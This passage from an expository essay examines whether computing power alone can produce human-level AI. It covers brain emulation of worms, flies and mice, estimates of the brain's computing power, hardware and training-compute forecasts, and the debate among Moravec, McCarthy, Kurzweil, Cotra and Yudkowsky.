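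Lillicrap and Kording explain this with games. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows just three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similar set of rules for Go, despite centuries of instruction books. Recognising objects seems to be more like Go. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, don't readily compress below about 100,000 parameters, and the compressed versions are no easier to understand. Lillicrap and Kording think this is because the world is full of arbitrary facts. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them and that a famous song describes some red ones, but no general principle implies these facts.

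Some researchers propose describing a neural network by its architecture (how the units are arranged), its learning rule, the objective it is trained for, and the data it learned from. The first three fit on a few pages. The data can't be compressed much, but nobody has to understand all of it. The researchers suggest that neuroscientists should similarly ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

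For an artificial network, this recipe is a description in Kolmogorov's strict sense, because running the same training program on the same data with the same random numbers produces the same network, down to the last parameter. AlphaZero is an extreme case because it generated its own data. Its tens of millions of parameters can, in principle, be reproduced from a modest amount of code, the rules of the game and one starting number for the random-number generator. This description is very short, but computing the parameters from it took thousands of specialised chips.

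Kolmogorov complexity ignores how many steps a computation takes, whereas von Neumann wanted a theory that counted them. A child's visual system takes years to develop from a genome and experience. His conjecture therefore survives only as a claim about finished systems. There may be a short recipe for growing a system that sees, but no short account of how the grown system recognises that two things are alike.

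Even that weaker claim doesn't hold for every network. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes an artificial network of 5,000 neurons whose wiring is so regular that six numbers describe the state of the whole network at any moment. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses networks that first memorise their training examples and later, suddenly, begin to answer new ones correctly. Their internal complexity typically falls when this happens. The network that learned to add by rotating around a circle is one of these, and its method can be explained briefly with trigonometry. Tasks with an exact rule can evidently produce networks with a short explanation. Vision might also have parts that can be explained this way, along with many particular facts about objects such as balloons.

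A recipe for building an intelligent network is more useful than a finished network, because it can be applied to new problems. Nobody knows the brain's recipe in enough detail to follow it, but copying a finished brain would avoid the need for it.

### From tissue to program

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for copying brains distinguishes simulation from emulation, and Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the distinction. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, down to some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model will probably invent an answer, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

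The work has five main steps:

1. Researchers record neurons in a living animal, often by making them glow when they are active.
2. They preserve the dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope.
3. Software traces every neuron through the stack of images and marks the synapses, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections.
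4. Modellers choose equations for the neurons and synapses, and use the recordings to set the values that the images don't show.
5. They run the model, ideally in a simulated body, and compare it with recordings they held back and with what happens when they switch off particular neurons in a real animal.

The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail for the fourth step. Near the top of the list, a neuron is a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires. Further down, the model includes electrical currents in each branch of the neuron, then its chemistry, its proteins, and individual molecules and quantum effects. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that running a human brain in real time would take 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with simple firing neurons, 10²² with detailed currents and 10⁴³ with individual molecules. A cluster that performs 10²¹ operations per second could easily run the simple model in real time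 and the model with detailed currents at a tenth of that speed, but it would need about three hundred trillion years to simulate one second of the molecular model.

Most of the experts polled at a workshop expected that copying a brain would require a level of detail between simple firing neurons and cell chemistry. Within that range, the computing power needed varies by a factor of ten million.

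### The worm after forty years

The worm *C. elegans* is the best test of whether hardware is the obstacle, because an ordinary home computer can run a model of all 300 of its neurons. John White and colleagues published its connectome in 1986, after fifteen years of tracing neurons by hand in images of several worms. Researchers have since mapped about ten more. But the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 website quotes a common complaint about the field that there is "still no convincing digital worm". No model reproduces the full range of a worm's behaviour, which includes finding food, avoiding harmful chemicals and learning which smells to follow.

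One reason is that the wiring diagram leaves out much of what determines the worm's behaviour. It doesn't show how strongly a synapse acts, and it often doesn't show whether the synapse excites or inhibits. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues tested the diagram by switching on neurons with light and measuring how others in the worm's head responded, across 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently from what was expected from the anatomy, because neurons also release chemicals that affect cells they have no synapse with. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no worm simulation yet includes neuropeptides, a large family of these chemicals.

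The most complete worm model they describe is BAAIWorm, from 2024. It simulates 136 neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a body with 96 muscles in simulated water. The model worm zigzags towards food much as a real one does. However, its builders had to use an optimisation program to adjust the synapse strengths until the simulated activity resembled recordings from real worms. Many different combinations of strengths can produce similar activity, so the match doesn't show that the program found the ones in a real worm.

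A rival approach ignores the biology and trains a general neural network to predict worm activity from past activity. In 2024 Quilee Simeon and colleagues pooled recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues extrapolate from those results to estimate that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, and faster computers would not supply those recordings.

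Zanichelli and colleagues attribute the limited success of the first worm projects largely to immature tools for recording and stimulating neurons, which could not yet supply the data a model needed. This is a fair defence of the people involved, but it also means that the projects lacked measurements even though they already had enough computing power.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

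The fruit fly has provided better evidence for copying. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software did most of the tracing, and correcting it took 33 person-years. Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the 2025 report, and his colleagues then turned the map into a working model.

They used a standard simple neuron. Its voltage V leaks back towards a resting value and rises or falls with its input I:

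τ dV/dt = (V_rest − V) + I,

where τ sets the speed of the leak. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. The effect of one neuron on another is W × n, where n is the number of synapses between them in the connectome. The sign is positive or negative depending on which transmitter the first neuron probably uses.

The researchers fitted only one number, the constant W, which is the same for the whole brain. They set it so that strongly activating the neurons that taste sugar would make a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. Then they activated or silenced other neurons in the model, mainly in the circuits for feeding and for cleaning the antennae, and compared the results with experiments on real flies. Of the model's 164 predictions, 91% were correct. The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons with no known role in feeding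 would suppress it, and experiments confirmed this.

This is the strongest result so far for copying a brain without understanding it. The model contained no description of feeding, and its one fitted number could not have encoded the answers. But the tests covered only two circuits, both of which biologists already knew well, and a score of 91% means less if many of the predictions were easy. The model's neurons are inactive until a researcher activates them, whereas a living brain is always active. The model also omits direct electrical contacts between neurons and most of the chemical signals that proved important in the worm.

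Janne Lappalainen and colleagues combined copying with learning in a model of the fly's visual system, also published in 2024. They took the wiring of some 45,000 neurons from connectome data, held it fixed, and set the unknown values by training the model to detect motion in film clips. The trained model reproduced known properties of real neurons, such as which direction of motion certain cells prefer, although they had not fitted it to neural recordings. It did much worse when they gave it the wrong wiring or the wrong signs, which mark connections as excitatory or inhibitory, so the connectome contained information that training on the task did not replace.

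A lifelike video is much weaker evidence. In 2025, Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues built a virtual fly that walks, flies and makes sharp turns. An ordinary artificial network, trained partly to imitate recorded movements, controls it without using any fly's wiring. A company that announces an emulated fly should therefore have to show that the copied connections produce the behaviour, for example by cutting some of them and getting the same deficits as in a real fly. It should also say which parts of the controller it trained or wrote by hand.

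### The mouse and the cost of a map

The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the whole brain. The MICrONS consortium recorded the activity of some 75,000 neurons there while the mouse was alive, then imaged the tissue and found about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025, people had corrected the tracing of outgoing fibres for only about 1,700 neurons.

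In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons reports a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging an entire mouse brain would cost $200 to $300 million and that human proofreading would add $7 to $21 billion. Better tracing software has since cut error rates by a factor of ten or more. Zanichelli and colleagues think the software has brought the cost of proofreading down to about that of imaging for volumes of a cubic millimetre. Computation is replacing human work here, but only clerical work.

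They also estimate that a simple model of every neuron in a mouse brain would need about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. One current AI chip can do that much arithmetic, and four to seven have enough memory, although moving signals between chips fast enough would be difficult. Researchers could therefore probably run such a model if they had one.

In the Blue Brain Project, which began in Switzerland in 2005, computing power got ahead of measurement. The project's best-known recent model covers part of a rat's cortex, with 4.2 million detailed neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. No map of those synapses existed, so the software placed them wherever branches of neurons came close together, then removed enough to match the densities seen in real tissue. The model reproduced some recorded patterns of activity, but the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that a brain wired this way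 is realistic only in a statistical sense. Two brains with the same wiring statistics can hold completely different knowledge.

For humans, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes emulation as "likely a few decades away".

### Knowing which details matter

Anyone copying a brain has to decide which details to include. Someone copying a letter by hand can leave out a coffee stain because he understands what writing is, but nobody understands brains that well. Zanichelli and colleagues describe it as an open question which biological details an emulation needs, and their candidates include hormones, the supporting cells around neurons and the diffusion of signalling molecules. Copying everything would take 10⁴³ FLOP/s, which is not feasible. Choosing a level of detail therefore means relying on a theory of how the brain works, however crude, and a wrong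 choice could produce a very expensive model that does nothing.

Defenders of emulation reply that copying a brain requires understanding its parts, but much less understanding of the whole. Von Neumann made the same division in his lecture when he treated neurons as black boxes with known responses, left their inner workings to physiologists, and asked only what networks of them could do. Someone who knows exactly how each transistor behaves can copy a chip and run a chess program on it without knowing any chess.

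Zanichelli and colleagues also propose to find out by experiment which details matter. They recommend collecting everything measurable from worms, flies and zebrafish larvae, building the most detailed models possible, and seeing what each kind of detail contributes. Zebrafish larvae are promising because researchers have recorded about 70,000 neurons in one animal, most of its brain, and are mapping the wiring of that same fish. They can then check whether adding the wiring to a model improves its predictions of the fish's brain activity. The proposal is close to Moravec's method of trying many wasteful schemes and learning from the results, except that each trial needs new measurements as well as computing time.

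The reply is reasonable, but it makes emulation depend on a long programme of research into neurons, and results from small animals may not carry over to humans. Many of the worm's neurons send smoothly varying signals instead of the all-or-none pulses that mammals mostly use, and a fly can't show whether a model has kept the details that support language. Failures would also be hard to interpret. If an emulated mouse lay still, its builders would have to know a good deal about how a mouse brain works to tell whether the fault lay in the map, the synapse strengths or some missing chemical.

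## Estimating the brain's computing power and projecting hardware growth

Forecasters have often avoided the question of which biological details matter by asking, more crudely, how many operations per second a computer would need to do everything a brain does if someone already had the right program. With that number and a graph of falling computer prices, they can read off the year in which a machine as powerful as a brain becomes affordable.

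### From the eye to the brain

The factor of about a million in Moravec's 1976 essay came from two calculations. The first was about vision:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated an image as a million points, or pixels.
2. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that applies one simple operation, such as finding edges. He concluded that the visual system applies about a thousand operations to each image.
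3. The eye handles about ten images per second, which makes 10,000 million-pixel operations per second.
4. A PDP-10 needed at least 10 seconds to apply one operation to a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, about a sixteenth of a million, so a full million would take 160 seconds.

Multiplying 10,000 by 160 gives a gap of 1.6 million. Moravec then cut this to 100,000, because a computer might not need to apply every operation to every part of every picture. The estimate's weakest assumption is that the rest of the visual system computes as intensively as the few layers that biologists had studied.

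Moravec's other calculation covered the whole brain. He measured computing power by how many different states a system could reach in a second, expressed in bits. If 40 billion neurons can each switch on or off every millisecond, the brain's power is 40 × 10¹² bits per second. That is nearly five million times the PDP-10's maximum of 8.5 × 10⁶, a ratio Moravec rounded to "about a million". But he also noted that a machine with 100,000 switches, rewired for each new task, could reach 10¹² bits per second. The brain's figure is only forty times higher than that, so most of the original gap came from comparing a specialised system with a general-purpose one.

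### McCarthy's slow run

McCarthy thought Moravec should have allowed a bigger reduction for skipping unnecessary operations. His best objection applies even if the estimate is right. A slow computer can do the same calculation as a fast one but takes longer. If vision means applying a thousand operations to a picture, and each takes 160 seconds on a PDP-10, then that machine can fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. The newer KL-10 would need about nine hours. In his comments, McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so the brute-force solution to vision "should be demonstrable".

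This reply to the claim that brute-force solutions were already known is very hard to rebut. Moravec could have argued that the PDP-10 had too little memory, since a million-pixel picture with eight bits per pixel would have nearly filled its 9.4 million bits. But the program could have kept its intermediate results on disk, which would have slowed the demonstration without preventing it.

The objection weakens Moravec's argument about experiments much less. Programs rarely work the first time, and a hundred attempts at 44 hours each would have occupied the whole machine for six months. Researchers did give slow demonstrations of simpler abilities. Moravec recalled that by 1980 the Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot with a camera, could find its way through an obstacle course, but took five hours to cover 30 metres. By 1998, programs could pick out objects in a cluttered bin in about an hour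 on a 10 MIPS computer.

McCarthy's test leaves out the computation needed for training, as a modern example shows. ResNet-152 is a neural network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, says it takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one image and about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train the network. If a PDP-10 did a million of these operations per second, which is generous, it could have classified a photograph in under three hours, but training the network would have taken more than 300,000 years.

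McCarthy was right that a computer of the 1970s could, given time, run a useful vision program, and that nobody had such a program. But the method that eventually produced these programs needed far more computing power than those computers had. Running a program slowly on a single picture would not have revealed this.

### Why later estimates differ

In 1998 Moravec instead compared the retina with robot vision programs. The retina sends signals about roughly a million points ten times per second, and the programs needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point, so matching the retina would take about 1,000 MIPS. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so he estimated its computing power at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

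Moravec checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a 3 million MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one in thirty. But nobody had measured that efficiency. If his estimate had been a hundred times higher, one in three thousand might have seemed just as plausible, so the check provides very little support for his estimate.

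*Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) contains a better criticism. Anders Sandberg noted that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and concluded that Moravec's estimate might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. In fact, this would make it too large, because a smaller multiplier lowers the estimate. Moravec defended scaling by volume, arguing that evolution can build one big neuron as easily as two small ones. Sandberg also estimated the number of signals between groups of cortical neurons at 10¹⁶ per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

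The inventor Ray Kurzweil had also estimated the brain's computing power by counting signals. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence* (1992), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020) presents the main results of Carlsmith's work for Open Philanthropy, in which he consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. The method he trusts most starts from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and assumes that a neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second on average, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals arrive at synapses each second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP to model the effect of each signal, which gives a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The same total leaves between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron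 for computing whether it fires.

| Estimate | Basis | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10¹⁴ |
| Sandberg, 1998 | Signals between groups of neurons | 10¹⁶ |
| Kurzweil, 1992 | Connections, 200 calculations per second each | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Signals at synapses, low firing rates | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Networks that classify images, scaled up | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
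| Carlsmith, 2020 | Networks that imitate the retina, scaled up | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |

Much of the gap between Kurzweil's estimate and the lower ones comes from the firing rate he assumes. If he assumed one signal per second instead of 200, his total would fall to 10¹⁴, the same as Moravec's.

The two retina estimates also differ because Moravec counted only the instructions needed to detect edges and movement. The retina also adapts to changes in lighting, anticipates motion and signals when something expected fails to appear. Neural networks trained to predict its output use about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. These networks may use more computation than the task needs, so the true figure could lie anywhere between the two estimates. Scaling from the retina to the whole brain multiplies the figure by a thousand to a million, depending on whether the comparison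 is by neurons, volume, synapses or energy use.

Physics gives a very rough upper limit on the brain's computing power. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP per second. The limit isn't certain, because the brain need not work by operations like these, but several experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that the brain does far less. He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹.

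These estimates describe how much computing power would be sufficient, which may be far more than the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. A builder can work out that 100,000 bricks would do the job of the steel, but a better design might need far fewer. So estimates of this kind cannot refute McCarthy's view that a well-programmed computer of the 1970s could have been intelligent.

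### Reading a date off a curve

To turn an estimate into a forecast, start with the power P that a fixed sum buys in year t₀, and let T be the number of years in which that power doubles. If the trend continues, the same sum will buy the brain's power C in the year

t = t₀ + T × log₂(C/P).

Because the projected date depends on the logarithm of the brain's computing power, C, an estimate of C that is ten times too low moves the date by only 3.3 doubling times. Errors in the doubling time matter more because the whole wait is proportional to it. In 2000 Moravec estimated that the human brain was a million times more powerful than personal computers, a gap of about twenty doublings. Doubling every year would close the gap by 2020, every eighteen months by 2030, and every two years by 2040.

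In 1976 he expected computing prices to fall by a factor of 1,000 within ten years, rather than the 100 his trend line implied, because mass-produced microprocessors had just arrived. A million dollars would then buy the equivalent of a million small computers and put "human equivalence within reach". By his later figures, a mid-1980s workstation cost about $10,000 and ran at about 1 MIPS, roughly the speed of a PDP-10. A million dollars therefore bought about a hundred PDP-10s' worth of computing, one ten-thousandth of what he had forecast.

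*Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes how Moravec's forecasts changed. He remembered the first plan as being on the scale of the Apollo programme and costing a few billion dollars, although the 1976 essay mentions only a million. By the end of the 1970s he expected a powerful enough supercomputer in about twenty years. In the mid-1980s he raised his estimate of the brain's computing power from 10¹² to 10¹³ operations per second and predicted a $10,000 machine by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised the estimate to 10¹⁴, basing it on volume instead of neuron counts, and predicted a $1,000 machine by about 2030.

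That last hardware forecast was fairly accurate. By 2020 a single V100, a chip used for AI, could perform up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and cost about $10,000, and graphics cards for home computers reached similar speeds in the next few years. Home computers had the power Moravec wanted before his deadline, if one FLOP counts as one instruction, but they did not become as intelligent as people when they reached it.

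Kurzweil's forecast of when personal computers would match the brain's speed was too early. In 1992 the best specialised machine he could find was about 150 million times slower than his figure for the brain, and he expected a personal computer to close that gap by 2012. He reasoned that the number of computing elements and the speed of each would double every eighteen months, so power would quadruple. If power only doubles in that time, the same calculation gives 2033. The V100, which came out five years after his deadline, was still 200 times too slow. He also predicted that personal computers would have enough memory by 2019, but he warned in the same article that speed and memory would not automatically produce intelligence.

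Bostrom (1998) used the same approach in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, comparing estimates of the brain's power with hardware trends. He argued for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of this century, or by about 2033.

### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, argues that AI advanced slowly because its researchers did not benefit from the growth in computing power. Computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. Moravec traces this to budgets. AI laboratories used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade, each cheaper than the last but only about as fast. Once prices stopped falling, the power available to AI programs grew quickly,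 reaching about 500 MIPS by 1998, and machines began to recognise speech and drive across the country. Chess programs, by contrast, had improved throughout because computer companies lent their developers the fastest machines for publicity.

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that a lack of computing power had held most researchers back. Many had avoided vision, speech and chess because those fields obviously needed fast computers. They chose problems where they thought programs were limited by a lack of knowledge. Moravec's examples came from the fields these researchers had avoided, so they could not show that faster computers would have helped elsewhere.

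Hanson also pointed out that, if computer speed sets the pace of AI progress, a funding agency should dismiss most researchers and give the rest supercomputers. Moravec worked through an example in which 1,000 researchers each cost $100,000 a year and have a 100 MIPS computer that costs the same. Human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS and computing power doubles yearly, so they reach the goal in year 20. If the agency dismisses half of them and doubles everyone else's computing power, they reach it in year 19. If it keeps ten people and gives each a $10 million machine, the hardware is ready in year 14.

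But Moravec did not think ten people could make enough discoveries in the time. He thought AI required a lot of trial and error and that many contributions depended on luck, so many people had to buy "lottery tickets". He still called computing power the pacing factor "under current circumstances". That position is sensible, but it means only that computing power was scarcer than research effort in 1998, and it no longer supports the thesis that hardware alone is enough. Hanson noted that if extra workers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap.

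The improvement after 1990 fits Moravec's story, but it can't separate hardware from ideas, because researchers were also adopting methods that learn from data.

### Counting a lifetime of operations

The older forecasts compared a brain with the computer needed to run a finished program. Training a program can take a billion times more computation than running it once, as it did for ResNet-152. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast for Open Philanthropy therefore used Carlsmith's figures to estimate training compute. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains how her forecast treats training compute as the main bottleneck.

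Cotra used several "biological anchors", the simplest of which is the computation a brain performs while growing up. Others are based on the training that a neural network of roughly the brain's power would need, or on the size of the genome. The largest is the evolution estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP. She weighted each anchor, then projected falling prices, rising budgets and better algorithms to find when somebody could afford the training. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she summarised the result as about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036, with a median of about 2050. By then her own median had moved to about 2040.

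The childhood calculation is easy to repeat. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs about

10¹⁵ × 9.5 × 10⁸ ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

in that time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that OpenAI spent about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on training GPT-4, the language model it released in 2023, and that xAI spent about 5 × 10²⁶ on Grok 4 in 2025. Those are about 20 and 500 lifetimes. A cluster that performs 10²¹ operations per second gets through a lifetime's worth in about seventeen minutes.

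GPT-4 could pass professional examinations and Grok 4 could solve difficult mathematics problems, but neither could do an ordinary office job for months without supervision. Using as many operations as a brain performs in a lifetime was evidently not enough to match everything a person learns to do in that time, at least with the methods of 2023 and 2025.

A defender of brute force could reply that the brain does more than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At the top of Carlsmith's main range, a brain performs 10²⁶ FLOP in a lifetime. Training GPT-4 took only a fifth of that, and training Grok 4 took about five times as much. At 10²¹ FLOP/s, which he thinks unlikely, even Grok 4 used less than a thousandth of a lifetime's computation. The defender can also say that a child does not start from nothing, because evolution has already shaped the brain. On that view, a fair comparison includes some of evolution's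 computation, though nobody knows how much. For this reason, Cotra assumed that a machine would probably need several orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs in a lifetime.

Both replies are reasonable, but they make the original forecasts much less informative. If matching the brain might take 10²⁴ FLOP or 10³⁰ FLOP, a forecast of when computers will reach "the" human level is little help in predicting when they will become intelligent.

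The brain may also learn more from each example. A child hears roughly a hundred million words by the early teens, while language models train on trillions. If the brain has a better learning method, then the missing ingredient is at least partly an algorithmic insight, though more computing power might still make up for the lack of it. These comparisons refute the idea that a lifetime's worth of operations is enough with any reasonable learning method, but not the idea that some larger amount is.

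### Software, brain science and biology

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued in 2000 that faster chips do not bring better software, because programs tend to grow bloated and brittle as machines improve, which uses up the extra speed. Kurzweil replied in Edge's *One Half an Argument* with the example of speech recognition. In 1985, $5,000 bought a recogniser with a 1,000-word vocabulary and poor accuracy, but by the time he wrote, $50 bought one with 100,000 words and much better accuracy. He also estimated that programmers' productivity doubles about every six years.

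The speech example is good evidence against the claim that software never improves, but the productivity figure supports Lanier's argument. Kurzweil thought the price-performance of processors was doubling every year, which would improve hardware a billionfold over thirty years, while programming would improve only 32-fold. He agreed that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the missing methods to come from the brain. He predicted detailed models of its several hundred regions within thirty years. Brain science has advanced more slowly than that, and the most capable AI systems draw little on such models.

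Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, made the objection more systematically in 2011. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks his argument into steps. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that software has to come from a detailed science of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought none of these was likely by 2045. He argued that science doesn't accelerate like chip production because the more researchers learn about the brain, the more complicated it turns out to be, an effect he called the complexity brake.

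Kurzweil replied that the brain's basic design can't be so complicated, since it has to fit in the genome. But even a short description could still take people a very long time to find. Language models have since weakened Allen's claim that building intelligence from scratch would first require a scientific understanding of human thought. They have acquired many abilities that nobody could have programmed by hand, and researchers still understand little about how they do it. Such progress can continue without advances in brain science, although Allen may still be right that it will fall short of human ability in some respects.

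Yudkowsky objected to any use of biology to predict when AI will arrive. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) is an invented conversation in which he argues with Moravec, Cotra's employer and others across several decades. He argues that brains and computers use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. A brain uses about 20 watts, he points out, but nobody expected AI to arrive when engineers learned to supply a computer with 20 watts. The number of operations an AI needs depends on the method, and each new method changes it.

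Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's chief executives, accepted most of the specific criticisms of Cotra's work. In reply, his article *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* argues that if a wasteful method would succeed with a certain amount of computation, AI should arrive by the time that amount becomes affordable, and probably earlier. Yudkowsky answers, in effect, that if better methods will predictably produce AI before that bound, a median forecast near the bound is predictably too late.

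Karnofsky's use of the anchors seems defensible as long as people treat them as bounds, but many readers wanted a date. Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, reports the result as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, which looks much more precise than the inputs. Yudkowsky gave few numbers, but he expected AI sooner than Cotra did. Two years later Cotra moved her estimate earlier, which is some evidence for his complaint.

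### What is growing now

Moravec was far off in assuming that nobody would spend tens of millions of dollars on a machine to do what a person can do, and that AI would therefore have to wait for $1,000 computers. A company can justify a huge machine for training because it can copy the trained model to as many computers as it likes.

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the performance of the leading AI clusters had grown about 2.5-fold per year, while their hardware cost and power use had both roughly doubled each year. In March 2025 the largest cluster was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion in hardware and needed 300 megawatts of power.

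Chips improve much more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar rises roughly 30% per year, which means it doubles in a little over two and a half years and grows tenfold in nearly nine. Moravec described a tenfold improvement every five years in 1976, and one every three years or slightly more in 1998. Training compute has still grown faster than chips have improved. It rose 25-fold from GPT-4 to Grok 4 in just over two years, or about fourfold per year. Cheaper computation explains only about a fifth of that growth, measured on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from companies buying more chips and running them for longer.

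Companies can raise spending quickly, but not forever. Pilz and colleagues calculated that if the trends held, the leading cluster of 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, about the output of nine large nuclear reactors. If the same cost trend continued to 2035, a single machine would cost about $5 trillion, roughly Germany's annual GDP. Long before that, growth in training compute would have to slow towards the rate at which chips get cheaper.

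If training compute grew fourfold per year from Grok 4's level, a training run would reach the evolution estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP around 2049. With a constant budget and 30% more computation per dollar each year, it would take until about 2150.

Even that assumes chips keep improving. In 1998, Moravec had a good answer to people who predicted the end of progress. Engineers had written similar warnings in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were 3 micrometres wide, and the industry had solved every problem they listed. He expected new devices based on quantum interference to take over when conventional transistors reached their limit. They have not, and manufacturers still depend on increasingly elaborate versions of the conventional transistor.

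Energy is the limit researchers can estimate best. In 1976 Moravec calculated that the PDP-10 used about ten billion times as much energy as the brain for the same amount of computing. A typical AI chip of the early 2020s does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 700 watts. If Carlsmith's best guess is right, the brain does about as much computing, and the chip uses about 35 times as much energy. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated that conventional chips could become about 200 times more efficient than they were then. At the recent rate of improvement, about 40% per year, chips would reach that limit in roughly sixteen years.

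Carlsmith warns that computers that model brains or run AI are also often limited by memory, or by the time it takes to move data between chips. More operations per second don't help a processor that is waiting for data.

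## Training general learning methods with more computation

Even if we knew the brain's exact computing power, we would still not know what program to run. Training gets around part of this problem, because programmers write only a learning procedure and the computer finds the numbers that make up the rest of the program. Since about 2012, this has been the most successful way to turn computing power into ability. How far it supports the hardware-alone thesis depends on what people still have to supply.

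### How errors become parameters

Take a language model that reads "close the" and has to predict the next token. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability p. Suppose it gives "door" a probability of 0.05, as the n-gram counts did, and the training text does continue with "door". Training then goes as follows:

1. The computer measures the error as −ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm. A probability of 0.05 gives an error of 3.0, a probability of 0.5 would give 0.7, and certainty would give zero.
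2. For each parameter, it calculates a slope, which is how fast the error would rise if that parameter increased. An algorithm called backpropagation finds all the slopes together by working backwards from the output, and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the prediction did.
3. It moves each parameter a small step against its slope. With a slope of 2 and a step size of 0.01, the parameter falls by 0.02.
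4. It moves on to more text and repeats the process until the text or the budget runs out.

Training keeps whatever reduces the network's error, without anyone specifying what grammar is or what doors are for. Being able to add helps a network predict what follows "47 + 38 =", so it may learn to add, as the one that Quirke and Barez examined did.

People still choose the architecture, the objective (here, predicting the next token), the data and the step size. According to *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026), choosing an architecture or training method for a dataset still relies largely on trial and error. Without running experiments, researchers cannot say precisely what changes when they replace one common version of the function f inside each unit with another.

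A bad network design can make extra computation useless. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft compared an image network of 20 layers with a similar one of 56. The deeper network took more computation and did worse, even on the pictures it had trained on. They solved the problem by adding the input of each small group of layers to its output, so that a group could pass its input on unchanged when altering it didn't help. With this change, which adds almost no computation, networks of 152 layers trained well.

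### Sutton's argument

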